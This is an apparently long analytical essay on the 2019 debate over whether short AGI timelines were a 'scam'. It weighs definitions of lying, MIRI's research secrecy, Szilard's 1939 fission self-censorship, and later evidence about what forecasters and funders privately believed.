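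If a title can be judged by how readers will understand it, Alexander has the better case against Taylor's. Most people who read that something is a scam will assume that somebody knows it is one. Alexander asked Taylor whether ordinary usage would settle the matter, and she said no, because ordinary language preserves popular confusions. She made an exception for contexts like popular news articles, where she thought common usage was important. A public essay with "scam" in its title is similar enough to a news article that she should have expected readers to take the word in its usual sense. "The AI Timelines Bias" would have described her evidence better.

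### Whom to blame

Taylor had another reason for the wide definition. She argued that blaming only conscious deception rewards people who conveniently forget things and avoid looking at their own motives. She imagined a seller telling a judge that he had enough information to know his chemical would not cure a customer's disease, but that he hadn't been conscious of it during the sale. She thought no serious court would accept this defense.

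The law gives her some support. A commenter who had been to law school wrote that American courts often treat reckless indifference to the truth as enough for fraud, though the rules vary between states. New York's Martin Act goes further and lets the state bring many securities fraud cases without proving intent. Other commenters suggested asking whether a person "should have known", which avoids guessing what they were thinking. For a forecaster, this might mean asking whether they had looked for evidence against their predicted date or kept a record of earlier predictions. Nobody in the thread worked out such a standard for AGI forecasts.

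Wei Dai gave several reasons for treating conscious deception as worse than unconscious deception. A conscious liar can put more effort into maintaining the lie and making it look true, and has presumably decided that lying is acceptable. Someone who is deceiving people unconsciously might stop if told about it privately. Unconscious deception is also hard to distinguish from an innocent mistake, so punishing it will make many people feel unfairly treated. Taylor accepted the point about effort and disputed the rest. She thought people who deceive themselves usually carry on after someone points it out, and can be harder to catch because they don't get nervous.

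Wei Dai also applied Taylor's standards to Taylor herself. He pointed out a logical slip in her comment and said she might have had an unconscious motive for it, a remark he would not normally have made in public. Then he asked whether this counted as lying too. Taylor agreed that he was probably right about the motive, called her statement hyperbole, and said she weakly thought it was a lie. Her answer was admirably consistent, but few people would take the accusation so calmly. And if "lie" also covers an overstatement in an internet comment, people learn little about Madoff from hearing that he lied.

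### One researcher under both definitions

Suppose a researcher at a nonprofit estimated in 2014 that AGI would probably arrive by 2050, and by 2019 had moved the date to 2032. Donors give more when the predicted date is earlier. She tends to examine arguments for later dates much more carefully than arguments for earlier ones. She believes the date she gives donors, and would give the same one to a friend with nothing at stake.

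One commenter on Davis's essay described several ways of telling someone you will arrive in ten minutes when it will take twenty, and judged which ones most people would call lies. The same distinctions apply to the researcher and can be used alongside Alexander's and Taylor's definitions.

| What is happening when she says 2032 | Narrow definition | Ordinary usage, in the commenter's view | Wide definition |
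|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks it will be 2050 and has decided to say otherwise | Lie | Lie | Lie |
| She hasn't thought of herself as lying, but would immediately say 2050 if nothing were at stake | Unclear | Lie | Lie |
| She believes 2032, but would find convenient mistakes if she checked her reasoning | Not a lie | Not a lie | Lie |
| She reasoned carefully and is wrong | Not a lie | Not a lie | Not a lie |

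The researcher belongs in the third row. Alexander would call her biased, and Taylor would say she was deceiving her donors and hiding it from herself. The commenter thought Taylor had this kind of case in mind, but that most people with short timelines belonged in the fourth row. If so, they would be innocent even by Taylor's definition.

The second row is a problem for Alexander, because ordinary usage seems a little wider than he allowed. People say "you lied" to someone who knew better but avoided thinking about it. A record of failed predictions can also make innocence less believable. *On Lies and Liars* describes a colleague who missed five self-imposed deadlines in a row and promised each time to meet the next one. The essay argues that by the fifth, the colleague was lying either to the writer or to themselves, though it concedes that calling this a lie is non-standard. The researcher,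 by contrast, has changed her forecast only once, and none of her dates has passed.

If both sides agree not to say "lie" or "scam", they can describe her in almost the same words: her date is too early, partly because of fundraising, and she doesn't know this. Alexander would still be reluctant to rely on that description. In an essay that the SSC Podcast (2019) released as a recording ten days after Taylor's post, he argued that accusations of bias are usually unproductive, because nearly everyone has some trait that an opponent can cite as a source of bias. A critic could accuse him of conservative bias because he was a well-off straight white man, or of liberal bias because he was a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area.

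Taylor would answer that refusing to discuss motives leaves out an important part of how the donors came to believe the 2032 date. She told another commenter that "you're rationalizing" isn't an argument unless there is evidence for it, but that people can't make sense of the world if they treat each other's mental states as private. On this view, the donors should ask the researcher about her incentives. Alexander would have them examine her reasons for 2032 instead, which works well as long as she is willing to share those reasons.

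## Can it be right to keep the reasons for a forecast secret?

Less than eight months before Taylor published her essay, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, told supporters in *2018 Update* (2018) that the institute's research would become "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. Taylor's unnamed organisation also kept secrets, so Vaniver understandably wondered whether she meant MIRI, his employer.

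### What MIRI stopped publishing

The policy covered research results, and Soares worried that nobody could tell in advance which results were dangerous. MIRI was trying to work out a clear theory of how to build an advanced AI that pursues the goals its designers intend. Such a theory might resemble interval arithmetic, in which a computer works with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. Interval arithmetic controls errors but doesn't make the computer any faster, so it is harmless for everyone to know about it. Or the theory might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to the discovery of machine learning. In that case MIRI might help someone build AGI before anyone knew how to make it safe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm.

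Several of Soares's other reasons were unrelated to danger. He compared MIRI's early results to Michael Faraday's journals on electricity, which were much less useful to others than James Clerk Maxwell's later equations. He also said that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time away from research. He wrote that MIRI's researchers shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. One LessWrong reader, commenting on *On MIRI's new research directions*, found the policy sensible because it would help researchers focus.

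Soares expected secrecy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and raise money, since donors would see less of what they were paying for. This is some evidence against the idea that MIRI adopted the policy to help its fundraising, though Soares also said that money was less of a constraint than it used to be. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI also predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its own publishing. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, thought MIRI's decision was useful if only because others could learn from the consequences.

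MIRI had kept some work secret before 2018, and in 2021 Taylor criticised its rule that researchers should not ask each other what they were working on. She argued that the rule hid only who had recently joined a secret project, which would tell an outsider almost nothing about AI. MIRI could have let people say that they had a secret project without saying which one. She suspected that the real purpose was to control people by isolating them. Another commenter thought that many researchers might have preferred staying quiet to judging every remark, but Taylor replied that the rule was compulsory. A badly designed rule is fairly weak evidence of a bad motive, and government employees with security clearances work under stricter rules.

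MIRI's 2018 policy was not about dates for AGI, on which its staff disagreed. Soares pointed out that his worry about publishing mattered less if AGI was near, because existing methods would then produce it before MIRI's theory could influence anyone. His argument is therefore strongest for people who expect AGI to take a long time. The organisation that Taylor left unnamed, which thought AGI was probably near, argued instead that its reasons for expecting AGI soon were also hints about how to build it.

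### Results, reasons and dates

Suppose a researcher discovers a much more efficient way to train AI systems, and this persuades her that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2032. Even if she is right to keep the method secret, she still has to decide what to say about the date. She could announce her forecast and say she can't reveal her reasons, or she could say nothing about AGI at all.

Taylor's complaint about claims that nobody can disprove applies only if the researcher announces the date. If the researcher keeps it private, outsiders may miss a useful warning, but nobody is asking them to believe anything. Taylor accepted that researchers should sometimes hide technical details, so a good argument for hiding the training method doesn't settle whether anyone should trust the forecast.

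### Why a reason might be dangerous

Vaniver gave an example in which sharing the reason for a forecast could be dangerous. Suppose someone has short timelines because "technology X and technology Y fit together neatly". If they say so publicly, somebody may combine X and Y, and AGI will arrive sooner. He admitted that secrecy has a drawback, because someone else may already have tried the combination and could tell the forecaster that it doesn't work. But he thought people could also learn this in private discussions, which were far better than no discussion and not obviously worse than a public one.

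Vaniver also argued that a strategy can reveal technical details even when nobody mentions them. His example was the Space Shuttle, which the US government justified as a way to save money, although the figures did not support this. He said the Soviets assumed that the Americans were being rational and must have a secret use for it, so they built a copy to be ready when they found out what it was. If there had been a secret use, he thought, the Soviets might have discovered it just by asking themselves what the Americans knew that they didn't.

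The example also supports Taylor, who had argued in the thread that people who don't know each other's strategies get scared, and that countries spy on each other partly to avoid unnecessary arms races. The Soviet shuttle, Buran, flew once, without a crew, in 1988. By Vaniver's own account there was no secret use to discover, so the Soviet Union spent a fortune because it couldn't make sense of an American decision.

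Vaniver's argument is also a problem for the unnamed organisation. If rivals can find a secret by asking what someone else knows, then announcing that AGI is near while keeping the reasons secret encourages them to start looking. It also leaves critics with nothing to check. A group with a genuine secret reason would do better to keep quiet about the date as well.

A LessWrong user called dxu, who had no connection with MIRI, defended people who can't explain their secrecy. He imagined a researcher, Alice, who believes a topic is dangerous to discuss. If explaining the danger requires understanding the topic, she can neither share what she knows nor explain why she can't. Outsiders who don't already trust her may conclude that she is lying or rationalising to gain status. If she is honest and right, they are punishing her for knowing something. Worse, he argued, a researcher who expects to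 have to justify her secrets might start avoiding the ideas that lead to them, and he cited Soares's description of researchers flinching from their own thoughts.

Taylor didn't believe anyone could be so completely stuck. Alice could argue from historical or hypothetical cases, or show her evidence to a third person whom both sides trusted. If she refused to do any of this, Taylor thought there was still a small chance she was right, but that she should lose some reputation because the chance was small.

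Taylor was right that Alice usually has something she can say. Vaniver had just explained his worry about X and Y without revealing what they were. But Taylor's argument doesn't require Alice to lose reputation. If her announcement tells outsiders little, they can keep their estimates of AGI unchanged without thinking less of her, which removes most of the unfairness. The effect on research is harder to dismiss, though Soares was reporting his own and his colleagues' experience with technical ideas. It is less clear that asking people how they arrived at a date would make their research worse.

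### What happened when physicists tried secrecy

Vaniver thought secrecy about whether nuclear weapons were possible had been sensible. Physicists tried to keep some of the evidence secret in 1939, and their attempt is a good test of his comparison.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, led the attempt. He had been thinking since 1933 about nuclear chain reactions, in which each nucleus that breaks up releases particles that break up others. *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 article by the historian Spencer Weart, describes how Szilard patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work and suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.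 They were right about the mechanisms he was considering then, but apparently wrong about his motive. This suggests that the potential to profit from a secret isn't enough to show why someone wants to keep it.

News that uranium nuclei could split reached New York in January 1939. Szilard suggested secrecy to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. They also disagreed about the odds, because Fermi soon concluded that uranium was unlikely to release enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. But Szilard could want precautions without being sure of a bomb, just as Vaniver's patient can take antibiotics without being sure of having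 Lyme disease.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says he told Joliot that English, French and American physicists should discuss the matter privately, and should publish nothing if they found that splitting uranium released neutrons and that a chain reaction might be possible. He added that he might send a cable. When weeks passed without one, Joliot's group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that uranium did release neutrons.

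Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing at Columbia. Fermi had reluctantly agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to delay their papers, but he thought the French publication left no secret to keep. Szilard disagreed because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons, which would determine whether a chain reaction could keep going. His friends won over several British and American physicists, and even Niels Bohr, who doubted the plan would work. Then Joliot refused, and according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, the attempt at self-censorship largely collapsed.

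*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, attributes Joliot's refusal to a letter already in print. Weart, who used interviews and private papers, gives a fuller explanation. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. He doubted that every laboratory would keep to the agreement. He also feared that if others published first, his group would struggle to raise money for its work on nuclear power. The financial incentive here favoured publication, so money does not always encourage scientists to keep secrets.

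In April Joliot's group published an estimate of the number of neutrons. Two days later the German chemist Paul Harteck and a colleague wrote to their country's war ministry about the possibility of a nuclear explosive. The timing suggests that the French paper prompted them, though the earlier discoveries might have been enough.

Secrecy worked better once more people joined in. By the middle of 1940 physicists outside the dictatorships were withholding most of their important results. One of these results was that carbon could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down so a reactor can work. In Germany Walther Bothe measured graphite, a form of carbon, and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans relied instead on heavy water, which was very scarce. An American paper might have corrected Bothe's mistake, although some historians think the Germans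 rejected graphite mainly because it was expensive to purify.

So Vaniver was right that scientists can have good reasons to hide evidence about what is possible, but their silence can also reveal that they are hiding something. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. His reasoning resembled Vaniver's Space Shuttle argument, except that in Flerov's case there was a real secret.

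The history gives much less support to an organisation that hides its reasons from everyone. Szilard wanted to hide his evidence from Germany, but he didn't try to hide it from his critics or the people he was asking for help. Under his scheme, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had discovered what, and cooperating laboratories in four countries would see the manuscripts. Fermi, who disagreed with Szilard about how likely a bomb was, worked in the same building and did the experiments with him. When Szilard and Albert Einstein wanted President Roosevelt's help in August 1939, they told him about the experiments that had alarmed them.

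### What secrecy costs

Taylor's main argument against secrecy concerned strategy, such as how to prepare for AGI and who should build it. She argued that anyone who hides a strategy must think that interested members of the public should have better beliefs about AI strategy, worse beliefs, or exactly the beliefs they have now. If their beliefs should be better, the answer is public discussion, which will do more good than harm overall even if some discussions are harmful. If their beliefs should be worse, they have reason to suspect that the person keeping the secret is acting against their interests. Taylor didn't discuss the third possibility separately, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if people's beliefs were already ideal.

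This argument is flawed because it treats beliefs as a single quantity. Someone in 1940 could have wanted physicists everywhere to understand the dangers of nuclear war better without wanting all of them to know about carbon. Taylor's exception for technical details covers this case, but Vaniver thought details were hard to separate from strategy. For instance, if someone's strategy emphasises the dangers of biology, people can infer something about how dangerous biology is compared with other sciences.

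dxu objected that Taylor had only a general presumption that better beliefs are good for people, which would apply to almost any subject. Someone with specific evidence that a topic is dangerous could reasonably reject it. This is true, but a presumption still matters to an outsider who hasn't seen the evidence.

Taylor had also encountered a much broader kind of secrecy, since the well-regarded person who discouraged her from writing about the technical arguments was not protecting any particular discovery. If everyone followed that advice, there would be hardly any public discussion of whether AGI was near, and sceptics would have to keep quiet too. Mistaken forecasts, whether too early or too late, would then take longer to correct.

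Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, described the harms of secrecy more concretely in his reply to Vaniver. He argued that without good public discussion of timelines, safety researchers are more likely to be wrong and to work on the wrong problems. Each of them also wastes time reconstructing the arguments and working out whom to trust. They also find it harder to coordinate when they don't know what everyone else knows. Outsiders, including other AI researchers, have less reason to take the field seriously. Ngo thought people could avoid some of this by publishing their probabilities and saying how much they relied on reasons they wouldn't share.

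Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, admitted that he put substantial probability on short timelines without explaining why. Readers who respected Shah could move their estimates towards his, but they couldn't look for mistakes in his reasoning or tell whether he was relying on the same evidence as other people with short timelines. He may have left out his reasons only because a careful explanation takes a long time to write, but the effect on readers was much the same as if he had kept them secret.

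Ngo's best point was that the more likely a private view is to be wrong, the less harm its publication will do. He thought most such views probably were wrong, because predicting the future is very hard and safety researchers had no great advantage over thoughtful machine-learning researchers in predicting how AI would reach human level. Suppose that publishing a correct reason does harm H, while publishing a mistaken one brings a benefit B because somebody corrects it. If the reason has probability p of being correct, publication is worthwhile when

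(1 − p) × B > p × H

At p = 0.2, secrecy makes sense only if the harm is more than four times the benefit. At p = 0.8, it makes sense if the harm is more than a quarter of the benefit. A forecaster who feels 80% sure but should be only 20% sure will therefore keep the reasons secret even when the harm is about a sixteenth of what would justify doing so. So motivated reasoning about dates can lead to unjustified secrecy, which then protects the motivated reasoning.

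Vaniver mostly agreed with Ngo, and singled out the point that sharing a thought is less harmful if it is probably wrong. This was a significant concession, though he could have added that a reason can be wrong about the date and still be useful to people building AI. Combining X and Y might speed up research by a year, even if it doesn't lead to AGI by 2032.

Vaniver had also said that he might have five reasons for wanting a discussion to be private but be able to share only three. When Ngo asked why the others had to be private, Vaniver gave the example of a student who hopes to advise governments and doesn't want her youthful opinions on record. She can't say publicly that she is hiding her views without revealing that she has something to hide. Her silence is understandable, but it protects her career, not the public. An outsider who hears only that someone has private reasons can't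 tell whether they protect the public or the person keeping them.

Ngo's historical comparison is less convincing. He asked Vaniver to imagine a debate two decades earlier about whether to publish the idea that an AI might repeatedly improve itself and quickly become far more capable than people. Publishing it might have encouraged researchers to build such systems, but Ngo thought it was clearly the right decision. Publication did help create the field of AI safety. But the same ideas attracted people who wanted to build AGI, and Hassabis met one of DeepMind's first backers through a conference on superhuman AI. Whether publication was right depends on how one weighs these effects, and the answer was not clear in 2019.

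### When each argument works

The case for secrecy is strong when a reason is specific enough to save a rival significant time and the people who know it can keep it among themselves. Szilard's attempt at secrecy failed in 1939 because Joliot's group could do the same experiment and did not want to stay quiet. An insight about AI that several laboratories are likely to find within months is similarly hard to protect, and publishing it does less harm because the others would soon have found it anyway. Even when secrecy is justified, some critics need to be allowed to see the reasons, as Fermi was, because otherwise the people keeping the secret may never find out that they are wrong.

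The case for sharing the reasons for a forecast is strong when they are general, such as the rate of past progress or the opinions of experts, because other people can already think of them. It is also strong when the forecaster is guessing from experience and may well be wrong, and stronger when the forecaster wants something from the audience. A researcher who privately thinks AGI will arrive by 2032 and plans her own work accordingly doesn't have to explain why to strangers. But if she asks them to give money or change careers because of that date, they are entitled to ask for her reasons, and to ignore the date if she can't give any.

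By this standard, MIRI's secrecy was easier to defend in 2018 than it would have been later. Soares wrote then that MIRI was trying to solve technical problems and had no plans to persuade the wider field. By 2024 MIRI had turned towards policy and public outreach. One reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the change but expected it to require quite different skills from MIRI's staff. Those skills include explaining to outsiders why they should believe what MIRI tells them.

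## What has since come out about the private beliefs?

In 2019 outsiders could not check what people at MIRI and similar organisations privately expected, or why. Some of those people have since talked about it. The best evidence is what they wrote at the time. The rest is mostly memory, with a little rumour. Memory is less reliable because people who have seen how AI developed may remember their old forecasts as better than they were.

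### What MIRI and FHI expected in 2017

MIRI had published a summary of its staff's beliefs more than two years before Taylor wrote her essay. In *2017 Updates and Strategy*, dated 30 April 2017, the institute told supporters that its senior staff now thought short timelines more likely than before. The researchers had not reached a consensus. On average, they gave a "moderately higher" probability to AGI arriving before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier, but their combined estimate still put a medium-to-high probability on AGI not arriving by then.

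"Medium-to-high" could mean 50% or 80%, and MIRI did not give anyone's individual forecast. About seven years later, Rob Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications, said from memory that he thought that in 2016 or 2017 various people there had moved their median dates for AGI earlier, to between 2030 and 2040. Those dates fit MIRI's statement from the time. Someone whose median is 2036 gives slightly less than even odds to AGI by 2035, but could honestly have told a visitor in 2017 that it would probably arrive within 20 years. If MIRI was the organisation Taylor meant, its cautious public statement and the alarming private claim she reported could therefore have described the same beliefs.

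In December 2025, Yudkowsky asked insiders to correct his account of what Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in Oxford had believed about AI (*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, 2025). Toby Ord, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, replied on the Effective Altruism Forum with the results of an exercise he ran there in 2017. Eight people, including Ord, had each drawn a curve showing the probability of AGI by each year, without seeing the others' curves. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. Six of the eight medians were 2035 or earlier, which counted as short timelines by the standards of the 2019 debate.

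People at FHI seem to have changed their minds quickly. In the estimates Cotton-Barratt used in his 2015 paper, AI within 20 years was only 0.22 times as likely as AI in the following 50 years. Anyone who held that ratio could have given AI within 20 years a probability of at most about 18% (0.22 ÷ 1.22). The two groups may not have been the same people, but the difference is large.

Ord's records also offer a small test of how well people remember forecasts. In the same thread, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill recalled that Ord's median in 2017 had been 15 years away, while on the curve it was 17 years away.

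These figures make it unlikely that people at FHI were consciously exaggerating. They drew the curves in private, with no donors to impress, and most of them expected AGI fairly soon. The curves can't show whether wishful thinking or friends' opinions influenced the forecasters. MIRI's staff and FHI's also knew each other well, so their similar dates are weak evidence that either group was right.

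### The confidential talk in 2018

MacAskill called this period "the Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017". As he remembers it, a couple of leading machine-learning researchers working on AI safety began arguing that AGI might be five years away. DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero had already frightened people. Many others, including close advisers to people at Open Philanthropy, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years.

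A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* remembered attending a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy either worked with closely or regarded as senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared that if they spoke openly, others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. The commenter kept that confidence and gave no names or further details, so outsiders can't check this one person's memory.

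If the memory is accurate, the hosts hid the forecast itself as well as the reasons for it. That fits poorly with Taylor's theory about fundraising, because people who exaggerate to attract the public's money have to make their claims openly. It fits better with a 2019 commenter's suspicion that people who believed AGI was near felt a duty to keep quiet. In that case, an outsider who counted published opinions would have underestimated how many people in the field had short timelines.

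But the talk also supports Taylor's complaint about secrecy. People who advised one of the field's largest funders were sharing an alarming forecast with a selected audience, and nobody outside the room could point out a mistake in it. Those inside may have found the forecast harder to doubt because being let in on a secret is flattering. A confidential talk can easily produce the "inner ring" dynamics that Taylor described in 2019, even if the hosts don't intend it to.

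### Taylor's account of MIRI

In 2021 Taylor published two essays on LessWrong about her time at MIRI. In the second, *Occupational Infohazards*, she wrote that its leaders seemed to be encouraging her to see many AI organisations as trying to destroy the world within 20 years. On this view, the organisations could not be reasoned with about safety, so projects such as MIRI would have to compete with them. The view closely resembles the argument about dangerous rivals that she had criticised in 2019, which suggests that she first heard some of that argument at work.

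Taylor also described an exchange that implied that MIRI already knew of a working design for AGI, and that she could come up with one herself on short notice, just by thinking and without hints. She found this ridiculous. More broadly, she complained that MIRI's secrecy rules hid the information people needed to judge whether the rules were necessary. By this account, even as a MIRI research fellow, she had been in much the same position as the outsiders in her 2019 essay.

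Soares replied to the first essay that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but that he recognised some of the conversations and felt she had misunderstood him. For example, she wrote that he said "we must" use nanotechnology designed by an AI to create a human emulation, a working copy of a person's mind in a computer. Soares said this had been his best concrete idea at the time, that he had no great confidence in it, and that by "we" he meant humanity, not MIRI. He remembered regular miscommunications of this kind before she left. He also wrote that a comment by orthonormal, a former colleague of Taylor's, more or less matched his own memory.

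Taylor thanked Soares and linked to his reply from her essay. She said she had meant the plan as an example and had not meant to suggest that MIRI was the group that would carry it out.

None of Soares's corrections concerned dates, and he did not deny that MIRI's leaders had expected AGI soon. But his reply weakens the story about a working design, because it depends on how Taylor interpreted a remark. Someone might have told her that the ideas needed for AGI probably existed already, and she might have taken that to mean MIRI had put them together. MIRI's later work gives no sign that it had. In December 2020, it told supporters that the mostly secret research it had started in 2017 had made limited progress.

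Another commenter in the thread with Soares rejected the suggestion that MIRI was partly an advocacy group, arguing that it had said almost nothing in public for four years. This is slightly exaggerated, but it's a reasonable objection to the claim that MIRI was using short timelines to attract publicity.

### Did short timelines help to raise money?

MIRI's finances in 2017 offer Taylor little support, because it is hard to tell from them whether MIRI's earlier dates for human-level AI persuaded anyone to give. MIRI announced the change in its timelines in April, and on 27 December MIRI (2017) reported that it had passed the last of its fundraising targets and reached a $300,000 cap on matching funds. But its income had been growing before the announcement, from $1.58 million in 2015 to $2.29 million in 2016. Cryptocurrency prices also soared in 2017, and some of MIRI's largest gifts that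 year came from people who had made money from Ethereum.

Yudkowsky complained of pressure in the opposite direction. He believed Open Philanthropy had distributed its money on the assumption that AGI was probably at least 30 years away and had less than a 10% chance of ending in utter ruin. He remembered its staff telling him in person that two reports represented its view, and that MIRI should expect it to base funding decisions on roughly those premises. Cotra's report, as summarised in Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), gave a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The other, by Joe Carlsmith, put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%.

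Cotra's dates are not directly comparable with MIRI's. She defined transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at 20% to 30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. An AI could do most intellectual work, and so count as AGI, years before it had that effect.

Yudkowsky, who expected AGI much sooner than Cotra did, thought money rewarded people who said it was far off. He suspected that researchers knew which opinions the funder preferred and adjusted to them, or that the funder chose people who already agreed. Taylor, who doubted that AGI was near, had used the same two mechanisms to explain short timelines. Both believed that the incentives favoured the other side, which gave them a convenient reason to discount its views.

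Several people with inside knowledge answered him in the LessWrong thread. Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, had written in 2021 that there was a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 and at least a 10% chance by 2036. He replied that the 10% chance had been plenty to justify urgent action, and that in those years he had spent a lot of time asking what the organisation should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He also recalled that many people at the time thought it should fund anything that could plausibly absorb the money, and he was glad to have resisted this.

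Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. As evidence, he quoted a 2016 post in which Karnofsky wrote that putting the chance of AGI within 20 years above 10% was important to giving the cause such high priority. The post is better evidence than anyone's memory because Karnofsky wrote it before the dispute.

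If they are right, an applicant had a lot to gain from convincing Open Philanthropy that early AGI was possible, but much less from convincing it that early AGI was likely. Raising the funder's estimate from 1% to 10% could have created a grant programme, whereas raising it from 30% to 60% would have changed less because the programme would already have existed. This is the same reasoning as Vaniver's Lyme disease comparison, and it implies that applicants had considerably less to gain from exaggerating.

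A former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that 30 years and 10% roughly described the funder's beliefs in about 2020. The researcher doubted that these beliefs much affected its technical grants, but recalled that someone from Open Philanthropy once declined to share a belief for fear that grantees would adopt it. The precaution is to the funder's credit, but it also shows that its staff took the pressure on grantees seriously.

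MIRI may have had a different problem with Open Philanthropy. One commenter repeated hearsay that academics had told Open Philanthropy's staff that MIRI's people were cranks, and that Open Philanthropy kept its distance to protect its own credibility. The commenter thought this fitted Open Philanthropy's published account of a grant to MIRI, for which the possible range was $0.5 million to $1.5 million. According to the commenter, Open Philanthropy chose the lowest figure because of the signal a larger grant would send. In October 2017, six months after MIRI announced its shorter timelines, Open Philanthropy awarded it $3.75 million over three years, mainly citing a new, favourable outside review of MIRI's mathematical work. Short timelines evidently did not rule out a large grant, but there is no evidence here that they helped MIRI get it.

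Yudkowsky also suspected that forecasters told Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear. One commenter replied that superforecasters had been much less impressed by AI than the funder's own staff. In 2022 they predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would cost $35 million, whereas Cotra had predicted billion-dollar runs by 2025. Forecasters trying to please the funder would presumably have given higher figures. Yudkowsky answered that they might have sensed that it secretly wanted them to disagree and predict later dates, though he also came to think it somewhat more likely that they had made an honest mistake. If both agreement and disagreement can count as flattery, the theory is about as hard to disprove as the secret evidence that Taylor complained about.

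### Have the withheld reasons become public?

When Tyre described the spread of short timelines in Berkeley in 2021, he said some of the people others trusted did not explain their reasoning, because of worries about information security. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the independent writer Gwern Branwen had by then made a relatively decent public case. Habryka said he felt much less confused about the basic argument that using a lot more computing power might be enough to reach AGI.

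Branwen set out this argument in "The Scaling Hypothesis" in 2020, after OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor. OpenAI had trained both models to predict the next piece of a text. The larger one could also do some arithmetic and pick up new tasks from a few examples, which nobody had specifically trained it to do. That January, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published evidence that such models improve predictably. Their prediction error, or loss L, fell with the computing power C used in training roughly as

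L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by only about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89), but the curve showed little sign of flattening. Branwen argued that small, steady improvements in prediction could add up to general intelligence without any fundamentally new idea.

This is a good candidate for the reasons people were withholding in 2019. It is both a reason to expect AGI soon and a hint about how to build it, which is how the unnamed organisation described its reasons. MacAskill also recalled that the researchers who argued for five-year timelines in 2017 were promoting a "scaling-first worldview", which connects it with the private discussions.

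But an outsider could have put together much of the argument before Taylor wrote her essay. MIRI said in its 2017 statement that existing techniques ran into surprisingly few obstacles when scaled up to play Go, and that this lowered its estimate of how many breakthroughs AGI would need. That December, researchers at Baidu published evidence that neural networks' errors fall predictably as they get more data. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling about every three and a half months. None of this proved that scaling would lead to AGI, but critics could have examined it, and anyone who relied on it could have cited it.

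The argument also fits MIRI less well than it fits the laboratories. Bensinger remembered people at MIRI thinking in 2017 that researchers could do enormously more with the techniques they already had. He did not remember them foreseeing the GPT models, and said many other paths AI development could have taken would have surprised the MIRI of 2017 less. If Taylor's unnamed organisation was MIRI, its secret was probably not that language models would keep improving with size.

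There is little dated evidence of what the laboratories privately believed. In a 2017 email to Elon Musk, which came out during his legal dispute with OpenAI, the company's leaders suggested that slow computers might explain all past failures to build AGI. The email shows they thought computing power was essential, but it is not a forecast. Some of OpenAI's staff must have seen early versions of the scaling results during 2019, so they probably knew more than outsiders when Taylor published her essay. Apparently, no laboratory document from before 2020 that uses scaling to estimate a date for AGI has come out.

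The reasons that MIRI's leaders later gave in public were often ordinary. In 2021 Soares put the chance of AGI by 2070 at about 85%. His first listed reason, that AI had plausibly come further since 1970 than it still had to go, did not need to be kept secret. MIRI had described the reasons in its 2017 statement as far from exhaustive, so its staff may have had others. If one of these was a technical idea that later failed, the people who had it would have little reason to publish it now.

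## Have the short timelines turned out to be wrong?

It is too early to judge the main claim. The unnamed organisation in Taylor's essay said in 2019 that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, so its forecast runs until 2039. The forecast of the executives in Edelman's survey who expected the singularity within ten years runs until the summer of 2028, or until 2029 if counted from the year Edelman published their answers.

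Some of the shortest predictions have already failed. Nearly half of those executives expected the singularity within five years, and it had not happened by the summer of 2023. One of the eight people whose curves Ord collected at FHI had a median of 2024. But people now argue about whether AGI is already here, which would have seemed strange in 2019. The newspaper Expansión reported in September 2026 that Marcus, still a sceptic, disputed that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI.

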